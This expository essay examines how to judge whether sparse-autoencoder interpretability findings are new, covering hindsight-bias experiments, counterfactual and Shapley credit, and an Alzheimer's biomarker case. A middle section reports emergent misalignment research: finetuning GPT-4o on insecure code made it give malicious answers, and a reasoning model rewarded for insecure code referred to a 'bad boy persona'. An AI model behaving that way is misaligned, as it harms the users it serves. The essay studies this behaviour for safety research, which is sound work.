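# Judging whether interpretability discovered something new: hindsight bias and counterfactual credit

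## What a discovery claim says and why hindsight distorts it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained machine-learning models. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit represents a direction in activation space, and the unit and its direction together are called a dictionary feature. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text, citations in scientific papers or the Golden Gate Bridge.

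Researchers also use these features to learn things they did not know, such as which properties of a news headline draw clicks. In a discovery claim, they say that examining features revealed a concept, or a link between a concept and an outcome, that people did not know before. They can use more data to test whether the link holds. But to judge whether anyone already knew about it, they have to reconstruct what people knew earlier, and people do this badly. Psychologists call the problem hindsight bias: once people learn an outcome, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

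### From activations to an announcement

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of D numbers. Reading those numbers one at a time rarely helps, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE re-describes the vector in terms of M features, where M can be larger than D but only a handful of features may be active at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the form now in common use, which works in three steps. The encoder first computes a score for every feature:

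$$\mathbf{s} = A(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{p}) + \mathbf{q}$$

It then discards all but the strongest scores:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(\text{TopK}(\mathbf{s}))$$

The decoder rebuilds the vector from what is left:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = B\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{r}$$

Here **x** is the activation vector, **s** holds the M scores, **z** holds the M feature values and **x̂** is the rebuilt vector. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices A and B and the offsets **p**, **q** and **r** to make the squared error ‖**x̂** − **x**‖² small. Each column of B is the direction of one feature. If M = 16,384 and K = 32, for example, at most 0.2% of the dictionary is active on any one input. The design is based on the assumption that a corpus contains many concepts but a single sentence contains few of them.

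Nothing in this training refers to clicks, diseases or any other outcome. The outcome comes in afterwards. A method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025, and that Peng and colleagues use as their leading example, runs roughly like this on a set of headlines with known engagement figures:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines (vectors that each summarise a whole text).
2. Score the features by how well they predict engagement.
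3. Keep the best predictors.
4. Label each one. A language model reads texts on which the feature is high and texts on which it is low, and describes in a few words what the high ones share.
5. Announce the result as a hypothesis: headlines that contain this concept receive more engagement.

Researchers can grade a label by having a language model mark which texts in a new batch contain the described concept, then measuring how well those marks agree with the feature's values.

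A discovery can also explain a model's own behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied a language model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that a feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the couplet, was active right after the first line, before the model began the second. The model was apparently planning its rhyme, and the researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model.

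Once a feature has a label, researchers can test the hypothesis without the feature. They can annotate the headlines for the concept directly and check whether it goes with engagement, so a sloppy feature can still lead to a sound hypothesis, and a bad hypothesis can be caught. Peng and colleagues rightly emphasize this. But the check only tests whether the hypothesis is true. If headlines about protests do get more clicks, the annotation study will give the same result whether the link surprises every editor or they have all been using it for years.

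### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues wrote their paper to explain an awkward pattern in the evidence on SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues had built 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Wu and colleagues found four simpler methods that beat the SAE at detecting 500 concepts. Prompting and finetuning also beat the SAE at steering a model's output towards a concept. After results like these, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said it would give SAE research a lower priority.

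In all these tasks the researcher starts with a concept and acts on it, whereas in hypothesis generation and the couplet study the researcher hopes to find one. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are weaker at acting on known concepts and especially strong at finding unknown ones. Part of their reasoning is that an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a token than the original activations did, so a classifier built on it starts at a disadvantage. But a researcher who does not yet know what to look for faces too many possible concepts to list, and an SAE supplies a list that is short enough to search and still expressive. On the headline data and similar datasets, Movva's method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word-sequence counts or direct prompting, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

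The distinction is useful but somewhat tentative. Peng and colleagues drew it after both sets of results were in, so it sorts known outcomes but has not yet been shown to predict new ones. They also acknowledge a growing number of good results for SAEs on known concepts.

Others question how much discovery is worth. In a discussion of DeepMind's negative results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He saw more promise in overseeing a model's reasoning where no labelled data isolates the part that matters. Marks also noted that ordinary methods had caught up in some cases. Semantic search did well in a model-auditing exercise, and linear probes (simple classifiers on raw activations) also identified spurious correlations. Another participant saw SAEs as one of several unsupervised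 techniques, like clustering, and was unsure whether they generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals.

Regardless of that dispute, much depends on what "unknown" means. Peng and colleagues explain in a footnote that the researcher "cannot specify the particular concept that answers their question". The concept itself may be familiar. Their example is a researcher who understands the concept of surprise but did not know beforehand that surprise in a headline predicts clicks.

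This definition is modest, and sensible for describing what a search tool does. It also fits how features get their labels. A language model writes each label in ordinary words, so the label nearly always names a concept people already have words for. A feature that tracked something with no name would more likely get a vague or wrong label. Most discovery claims are therefore about links, even when the announcement refers to new concepts.

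### Three senses of new

If a result is unknown in the footnote's sense, presenting it to readers as a discovery without qualification causes problems, because "discovery" can mean at least three different things.

A finding is *new to the analyst* if the person running the search could not have named it in advance. This is the sense used in the footnote, and it depends on who the analyst is. A computer scientist reading clinical notes will find many things new that a ward nurse would already know.

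A finding is *new to the published record* if no one has reported the link before. The fact that an analyst hasn't heard of the link is poor evidence that it is new. In 2023, Robertson and colleagues published a study of how negative wording affects engagement with headlines. An analyst who had never read it could run an SAE on headlines, get a feature labelled "negative or alarming language", and sincerely report a discovery.

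A finding is *unexpected* if competent people, asked beforehand, would have given it a low probability. What specialists expect can also differ from what the literature contains. Some findings are missing from the literature because specialists consider them too obvious to write up. Others appear in an old paper that few people have read, and most specialists would still think them unlikely.

One finding that Peng and colleagues cite shows how hard the senses are to tell apart by intuition. Tjuatja and Neubig used SAE features to compare two sizes of the same language model, OLMo2, and found that the larger one was better at correctly using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". It is hard to imagine anyone putting archaic spelling on a list of things to test, yet once you read the result, it seems obvious that a bigger model would cope better with rare spellings.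 That feeling is no guide to whether a specialist would have predicted the result if asked, for reasons that have been known for fifty years.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers on hindsight bias, which they describe as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event. Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments as part of his doctoral work at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and published them in 1975. A medical journal reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

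In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, with four possible outcomes. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. A "Before" group read only the passage. Four "After" groups also read a sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group, so three of the four groups read a false one. Everyone then divided 100% probability among the four outcomes, based on the passage.

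Among the English-speaking students, the Before group put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21.3% in the Before group and 38.4% among students told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons over four events, and the reported outcome was judged more probable in every one, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The odds rose by a larger factor for less likely outcomes, although part of that pattern is arithmetic, since the factor is calculated by dividing by the prior odds.

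Being told an outcome also changed how important readers found details in the passage. According to one sentence, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who were not told an outcome rated the sentence's relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those told of a British victory rated it 5.78, and those told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11.

The false endings matter most for discovery claims. Hindsight bias appeared for invented outcomes as well as real ones, so a result's truth cannot be what makes it seem predictable. A spurious link between a feature and an outcome should therefore look as natural in hindsight as a real one.

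Raising the probability after learning the outcome is not always a mistake, as Fischhoff himself pointed out, because an outcome is evidence about the process that produced it. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Four draws give two of each, and the chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. The fifth ball is blue. It is now reasonable to think the urn holds a somewhat larger share of blue than it seemed to before (57%, if all mixes were equally likely at the start). But it would be wrong to attribute the 57% estimate to someone who had seen only four balls.

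The other two experiments tested this. In the second, 80 students were told the outcomes and asked to answer as if they hadn't known them. They still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points more likely than the Before group did. Without the instruction the gap was 10.8 points, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. In the third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. So people failed to set aside what they had learned when estimating what they would have answered, and failed to nearly the same degree when estimating what others had answered. A reviewer deciding whether "anyone in the field" would have predicted a result faces the same task as the students in the third experiment.

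The replication record for this finding is mixed. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a mean effect of d = 0.60, where d is the gap between two groups in units of their spread. At that size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome rates it higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 66% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication of the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no difference between the groups. An exploratory pooling of all their comparisons gave d = 0.12, or about 53%. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the 1975 paper's entry in an atlas of replications kept by the open-science group FORRT, lists one success and two failures. Both failures included an extra study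 of depressive symptoms, so they may not be fully independent. The bias has appeared in many other designs and its existence is not in serious doubt, but its size is, so it would be unwise to subtract 10.8 points from a reviewer's verdict as a standard correction.

### Judging a study after reading its results

In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff extended this work from wars and riots to research findings. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises their study. All participants read how experiments had been set up. One group also learned the results, while the other considered the same results as hypothetical possibilities. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication, again by Chen and colleagues, with 608 people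 and an effect of d = 0.40.

Readers who already know the result undervalue the study, because the result seems like one they could have guessed. They also trust the study too much, because a result that seems natural also seems solid. The second error may well be more harmful when the link came out of a search through thousands of features.

SAE findings also come with explanations, which can make them seem more obvious in hindsight. A reader of a discovery claim typically gets a short label, example texts that fit it, and a sentence on why the link makes sense. In 1995, Wong gave people 12 studies of teaching methods, with either the real result or its opposite, and with or without a reason for it. Adding a reason made the stated result seem more obvious. Explanations can also keep people believing a result after its evidence is discredited. In an earlier study by Anderson and colleagues,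 participants explained data showing that risk-taking either helped or hurt firefighters, and they went on believing the conclusion after learning that the data were fake.

### What reduces the bias

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but it offers some hope for helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time.

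The best-known technique for reducing hindsight bias is to argue for the opposite outcome. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked participants who knew an experiment's result to explain how it could have come out the other way, the bias shrank but did not go away. In 2002, Sanna and colleagues reused the conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and asked people for thoughts about an alternative ending. Those who had to supply two thoughts saw the alternative as more likely, while those who had to supply ten saw it as less likely, presumably because they ran out of ideas and took the difficulty as a sign that the alternative was implausible.

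Munnich and colleagues may have used the same remedy by accident. They gave summaries of four psychological studies to 112 online workers and then to 166 students. They expected participants who saw the results to be less surprised, and those who also saw an explanation to be less surprised still, but they found little of either effect. Every participant had to explain an alternative result just before giving a rating. The researchers suspect that this step removed the bias they were trying to measure, but they couldn't check because they had no group that skipped it.

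Before deciding that a result was obvious, a reviewer can take a minute to write down two reasons why the link might have run the other way or been absent. If the label is "headlines phrased as questions" and the claim is that they get more clicks, readers might instead have resented being teased, or might have learned to skip such headlines. This exercise improves the verdict, but not enough to make it good. A cleaner solution, covered in a later section, is to have people state their expectations before they see the result.

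### Readers who knew it and authors who knew it

Authors may exaggerate their discoveries, but hindsight creates the opposite danger, that readers dismiss a real one. Suppose specialists would have given a link a 34% probability before seeing the result, and that learning the result moves their estimate to 57%, as it did for the students who read of a British victory. They now feel the link was more likely than not, and they call it expected. They would also have called it expected if their original forecast had been 60%, so an editor learns little from the complaint "we knew that".

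Authors have the same difficulty with their own past. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had students estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Some time after each trip, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates and to reconstruct any they had forgotten. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months, although the two intervals involved largely different students. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to recall lower probabilities than they had given, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

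A line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers shows the size of the shift. For events believed to have happened, the remembered probability was about 54 plus 0.37 times the original one, in percentage points. On that line, an original 20% is remembered as 61%. The low end probably rests on few answers, because unlikely events mostly did not happen, but the direction is clear, and the students seldom remembered having been very surprised.

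The same thing can happen to a research team that looks through SAE features, finds one that predicts the outcome, and writes the introduction months later. By then the team may sincerely remember having suspected the link all along. The paper then presents the result of an open search as a confirmed hypothesis, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is and hides what the SAE contributed. Features that led nowhere don't distort memory in the same way, because people's memory of their expectations shifts much less when those expectations fail. Merely browsing features may also distort memory somewhat. In work that *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate, people misremembered their earlier estimates after learning facts about *other* objects in the same domain, and this bias was associated with better estimates for new objects. A researcher who has read two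 hundred feature labels has learned something about the field and can no longer reliably say what seemed likely beforehand.

Authors can't rely on memory to avoid overclaiming either. An author who writes that a result surprised everyone is usually recalling their own reaction months later and attributing it to colleagues who never gave an opinion. If a reader objects that the result was obvious, the author can answer that this is hindsight bias, and sometimes it is. But the experiments show only that people who know a result overrate its predictability on average, and many results really were predictable. Both the reader and the author who invokes the bias need evidence of what people expected beforehand.

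## Stating what the finding is compared with

A finding can surprise every specialist even if the tool that produced it made little difference, because another team may have been about to reach it by a different method. Saying that an SAE "revealed" a link is a causal claim, so it needs a comparison with what people would have found, and when, without the SAE. Asking only whether someone would have found it anyway, as critics usually do, isn't useful, because almost anything true will be found if enough people look for long enough.

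### Making the question answerable

A reviewer first has to specify the finding and its level of detail, who would be looking for it, what data and tools they would have, and the date by which they would have to find it. Suppose a team announces that it used an SAE to find that headlines phrased as questions get more clicks. The reviewer could ask whether two data scientists with the same headlines and click figures, plus word counts and a language model but no SAE, could report this link by the end of next year.

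Changing any of these details can change the answer. Nearly anyone would have found that wording affects clicks, but few people would have come up with the claim that questions help health stories and hurt political ones. An experienced editor might already have the link in mind. A team that can ask a language model for hypotheses is also a tougher comparison than one that can only count words.

Counterfactual credit is then the difference between two probabilities:

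$$C(t) = P(\text{found by } t \mid \text{with the tool}) - P(\text{found by } t \mid \text{without it})$$

If the team has an 80% chance of making the finding by the end of next year with an SAE and a 50% chance without one, the SAE's credit is 30 percentage points. Credit can be negative, for example if training the SAE takes months that the team would have spent on a method more likely to produce the finding.

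After a success, setting the first probability to 100% is fine for estimating how much that success changed the date of the finding, because the finding did happen. But 100% is too high for deciding whether to use an SAE on the next problem, because that decision should also count the searches that found nothing.

### How much sooner

Often the interesting question is how long the world would have waited. Suppose an SAE has just produced a finding, and all other routes together would reach it at a constant rate λ. The chance that it would still be unknown after t years without the SAE is

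$$P(\text{still unknown after } t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

and the expected lead is 1/λ. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the expected lead is two years. The chance that nobody else would have found it is about 61% after one year, 37% after two and 8% after five. Since the SAE has already delivered, these figures are also its credit at each date. They start high and shrink towards zero, so a claim of credit without a date means very little.

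The rate probably won't stay constant. As AI systems do more research, trying routes that nobody had time for takes less effort, and many copies of a system can try them at once. λt in the formula then becomes the total rate accumulated up to time t. If the rate starts at 0.5 and doubles every year, the chance that the finding is still unknown falls to 49% after one year and 11% after two, and the expected lead drops from two years to about 13 months. The same automation would speed up SAE searches, so SAEs could produce more findings, each with a shorter lead.

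The expected lead is also very sensitive to small probabilities. A 10% chance that no other route would ever reach the finding makes the expected lead infinite, but raises the chance that the finding is still unknown after one year only from 61% to 65%. Other routes might never reach an odd finding like the one about archaic spellings, so it is safer to report the probability that the finding would still be unknown at a stated date.

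### Three teams and emergent misalignment

Interpretability has an unusually well-documented case of rival routes. In 2025 Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used the term emergent misalignment for narrow finetuning that makes a model behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a preregistered set of 48.

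At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to look for what had changed inside the model:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, using text from its original training data.
2. They ran the model before and after finetuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.
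3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They read the texts on which those ten were most active.

The strongest feature, labelled "toxic persona", responded to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the finetuned models behave better.

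Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues got a similar result without an SAE. As Wang and colleagues describe the method, they averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers, did the same for its aligned answers, and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{d} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{misaligned}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{aligned})$$

Adding **d** to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them more aligned.

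The result without an SAE was very probably public first, though the dates are close. OpenAI announced its result on 18 June 2025 in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, and Wang and colleagues posted the paper on 24 June. Soligo's preprint is from the same month and has an earlier serial number than that paper. OpenAI's announcement also refers to models from a companion preprint by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, which has almost the same serial number as Soligo's.

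*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes work by a third team, done in May 2025 in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The researchers trained SAEs on two smaller models, Llama and Qwen, and found features for villains, sarcasm and manipulation. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's similar work. Without the OpenAI team, they would probably have carried on and reported persona features themselves, so OpenAI's credit for the general idea is small. But both teams used SAEs, so the comparison doesn't show how either would have done without one.

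### Did they find the same thing?

The SAE's credit depends on how specifically one describes the finding. If the finding is "a single direction in activation space can turn the misbehaviour up or down", both June papers reported it, and the SAE's credit by the end of that month is about zero.

The case for the SAE is stronger on the details. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Such distinctions matter because models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Soligo and colleagues also extracted directions for particular kinds of misalignment, but they had to choose the kinds first. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful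 assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, separated features that drive misalignment from others that mainly protect against it, which would be hard to do with a single difference vector.

Even so, the idea of a persona did not depend on the SAE. As Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Betley and colleagues had already mentioned a "malicious persona". Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with rewards for insecure code, and it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning, where anyone with access to the text could have read it. The SAE contributed evidence that a particular internal feature causes the behaviour in GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning in that way.

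Comparing the two June directions mathematically won't settle the matter, because the papers used different models and a direction in one model's activation space has no fixed counterpart in another's. The fellowship team compared single features with a difference vector inside the same model. The cosines for its chosen features were between about 0.08 and 0.14, where 1 would mean the same direction. That is well above the 0.016 or so typical of two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, but a feature with a cosine of 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the vector's squared length. This suggests that a difference vector mixes many features together. But the evidence is indirect, because this team subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's, whereas Soligo's team subtracted activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones.

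The two results may also differ in how widely they apply. Li, Dai and colleagues repeated the subtraction on an open model, Olmo. The direction for bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.77 with the one for bad financial advice, but −0.04 with the one for insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in every misaligned model they examined, including the one trained on code. Perhaps only the SAE had yielded a control that worked for both bad advice and insecure code by June 2025, though the difference between GPT-4o and Olmo could also explain these results.

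Researchers still disagree about how much of the finding is correct. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the SAE analysis on four open models and found a feature that could raise an aligned model's misalignment rate to 62%. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment, and Li, Dai and colleagues argue that the finetuned models don't behave like models told to play an evil character. It is safer to give credit for finding features that can control misalignment than for showing that personas explain it.

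Once researchers knew that personas mattered, they soon found other ways to identify them. In July 2025 a group that included members of the fellowship team published persona vectors, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as differences between average activations, built from a written description of a trait. Those members had already seen persona features in their own SAEs. A year later Nadaf had a model read identical answers attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one, and extracted a small set of directions from the difference. Removing these directions throughout finetuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. These results show that personas could be found without an SAE, but not that anyone would have done it by then without the earlier papers. Having read those papers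 also makes the approach look more obvious than it was.

Wang and colleagues say that they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods. That is the right kind of claim for counterfactual credit, but they don't say how much faster. They also acknowledge that their case was relatively easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that produced it.

### When either method would have been enough

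Giving the SAE no credit for the broad finding is somewhat odd. The SAE and the difference vector can each produce the finding without the other, which philosophers call overdetermination. The formula above therefore gives both methods zero credit, even though together they produced the finding.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, deals with it by imagining that the contributors arrive one at a time. Each gets credit for what it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order. With two methods A and B, and v as the chance of the finding with a given set of methods, A's share is

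$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A,B) - v(B)]$$

If both methods are certain to succeed, the first to arrive gets all the credit and the second gets none, so each averages one half over the two possible orders. Suppose instead that A has an 80% chance of success and B an independent 60% chance, which gives them a 92% chance together. Removing A lowers that chance by 32 points and removing B lowers it by 12, which leaves more than half of the 92 points unassigned. The Shapley shares, averaged over both orders, are 56 points for A and 36 for B, which add up to 92.

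The split of credit depends on what counts as a contributor. If the contributors are the three teams, and each could have made the finding alone, each team gets a third, so the two SAE teams together get two-thirds. If the contributors are the two methods, the SAE gets half. Anyone who reports a Shapley share should therefore say what the contributors are.

A funder deciding whether to drop SAEs and keep everything else needs the removal figure, while Shapley shares are better for dividing credit. Each removal figure assumes that only one method is dropped, so a funder who saw zeros for two methods and cancelled both would lose the finding.

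### How often there is a rival

For more than a century, historians have collected cases of multiple discovery, in which people make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton went furthest, proposing in a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. Taken literally, this implies that every SAE finding would have been made anyway.

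Merton was more careful about timing. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. So nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given period. This means that λ, as used above, is unknown, and it falls when rivals leave. Merton warned that funders who support only one team, to avoid "wasteful duplication", could make a discovery far from inevitable.

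He also described a scientific genius as equivalent to a considerable number of less talented scientists, and a good tool can be described the same way. Suppose five ordinary teams would reach a finding at a combined rate of 0.5 a year, and a team with an SAE adds 1.0, which makes it equivalent to ten ordinary teams. Judged before the search begins, its credit is about 20 points after three months, 38 after a year and only 8 after five years, because by then the other teams would probably have reached the finding themselves.

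Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tried to test Merton's idea on a large scale in *Is Science Inevitable?*. Merton had collected only 264 cases, and Dean Simonton had gathered 1,434 over a decade. Li, Lin and Wu took 12,564 highly cited papers that later work tended to cite in place of their own most-cited source, and treated papers that replaced the same source as multiples. They concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples.

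Their work doesn't supply a base rate for SAE findings, though, because a collection made up only of multiples can't show what share of all discoveries are multiples. Their matching rule is also loose. It pairs Alan Turing's machines with Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, which are equivalent for some purposes and very different for others, much like a toxic persona feature and a difference vector.

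The distribution of discoverers across problems is more useful. If discoverers arrived at random, averaging one per problem, about 37% of problems would have none, 37% one and 26% two or more. Li, Lin and Wu found a much more uneven distribution in all four datasets they examined, with a few problems attracting many discoverers. An average rate would therefore mislead, and a reviewer should ask how many others were working on the particular problem. Emergent misalignment was a crowded problem, and OpenAI itself mentioned a substantial amount of concurrent research.

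### Dividing credit inside one study

Even when there is no rival method, saying "the SAE found it" credits one part of a study with the work of several. The table lists the parts of OpenAI's study and alternatives that worked there or in related studies.

| Part | What OpenAI used | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Bad advice and insecure code for finetuning, 44 test prompts for ranking features | Ranking on the finetuning data alone, which still put the main persona features in the top 100 |
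| Model | GPT-4o | Llama, Qwen and Gemma, as in Vetter and colleagues |
| Dictionary | SAE with 2.1 million features | Difference vector, for the broad finding only |
| Scoring rule | Rise in activity, then effect of adding the direction | Similarity to a difference vector, then effect of adding the direction |
| Labelling model | o3, alongside human reading | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Analyst | Researchers who recognised the features as personas | The fellowship team, which saw similar personas |

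Suppose all six parts are essential and none has a substitute. Removing any one loses the finding, so each has a removal credit of 100% and the total is an absurd 600%. The Shapley shares are one-sixth each. Now add a single substitute for the dictionary. The dictionary gets credit only when the other five parts are added before it and the substitute is added last, which happens in 1 of every 42 orders. Its share falls from 17% to 2.4%, the substitute also gets 2.4%, and the other five parts get 19% each. So a dictionary's share can depend heavily on whether an easy substitute was available. Testing this requires running the search without the dictionary, which a later section covers.

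Vetter and colleagues made this kind of measurement for a different part. They took the 200 features whose activity had risen most, picked out promising ones by reading their labels, and compared these with 50 features drawn at random from the same 200. Depending on the model, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, and the chosen ones 2.2% to 4.6%. Both groups came from the same dictionary and the same ranking, so the difference is due to the labels and the people who read them. The labels contributed less in OpenAI's study, because the researchers had tested all 1,000 candidates on the model before they interpreted the final ten.

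## Checking what was already known: the Alzheimer's blood test case

To estimate how likely a finding was without the SAE, a reviewer needs to know how close other people had already come to it. Much of that is recorded in papers, grants, patents and data archives, which usually carry dates and, unlike people's memories of what they expected, don't change once the result is known.

In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire announced that it had used an SAE to identify a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's. The claim is specific enough to check, but it has more than one version, and some look newer than others.

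### How to run the search

As when estimating credit, the reviewer starts by writing the claim down at several levels of detail. The reviewer then fixes two dates, the day the team first saw its result and the day it announced it. Anything public before the first date was available to the team. Anything that appeared between the two is better treated as parallel work, which doesn't make the finding old but does reduce the tool's counterfactual credit. The search itself goes roughly like this:

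1. List every name for the concept. Someone who looks only for "fragmentomics" will miss work on "fragment size" or "nucleosome footprints" that uses the same measurements.
2. Search papers, preprints and conference abstracts, including those that found nothing.
3. Open the study behind each citation, since several reviews may all be citing one small experiment.
4. Search grants, patents, trial registries and data archives, which show what people were working on before they published.
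5. Write to grant holders and authors of old abstracts, and ask whether they tried the analysis and why they stopped.
6. Log each item with its date, what its authors measured, what they found and which version of the claim it affects.

The fifth step takes the most effort, but it can change the verdict. If a team dropped the idea because its funding ended, the team could have made the finding. If the team ran the analysis and saw nothing, the new finding is either more surprising or wrong.

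Searching a single database isn't enough to establish that a finding is new. Elana Simon and James Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on a language model for protein sequences and compared the features with annotations in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. One feature responded to a short sequence pattern called the Nudix box. It was also strongly active on a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry didn't mention the pattern, but another database, InterPro, already listed the pattern for that protein. The InterPro entry is good evidence that the feature tracks the Nudix box, but it also shows that the annotation wasn't a discovery. The annotation is still useful for filling a gap in Swiss-Prot.

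An empty search only means as much as the search was thorough. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that someone has already reported a link, and that the search would turn up such a report 70% of the time. If it turns up nothing, the chance that a report exists is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5} \approx 23\%$$

With a search that succeeds 90% of the time, the figure is 9%. To estimate how thorough a search is, two people can search separately. If one finds 12 relevant items, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so they probably missed about one. This estimate tends to be too low, because both people are likely to miss the same obscure items.

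### What Goodfire did

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood, known as cell-free DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes mostly cut it between the spools, so the most common piece is about 167 base pairs long. Researchers call the study of these lengths and cutting patterns fragmentomics. The pieces also carry methylation, chemical marks that differ between cell types and help regulate genes.

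Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published on 28 January 2026, describes a joint study with the company Prima Mente. Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA and methylation data, then used it to detect Alzheimer's in blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford study. About half had a clinical diagnosis, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

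The samples contained more than 30 billion DNA fragments. The researchers kept only the fragments that overlapped regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's. A second model combined Pleiades' representations of these fragments into one summary per region, then combined those into one summary per person, from which it predicted the diagnosis. Goodfire wanted to know what the prediction relied on.

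1. The team trained probes to read particular biological properties from Pleiades' last layer. Fragment length and methylation were easy to read, and position in the genome was harder.
2. It trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.
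3. It plotted the fragments' representations and found that they lay along a U-shaped curve ordered by length. It used the shape of the curve, along with earlier biology, to choose length ranges worth measuring. (Goodfire describes the curvature as lowest near 167 base pairs in one passage and as peaking there in another, so a reviewer should ask how it chose the ranges.)
4. It then set Pleiades aside and calculated seven length statistics in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidate predictors. It repeated the selection on 100 resampled versions of the training data and kept the 11 predictors that passed at least 90 times.
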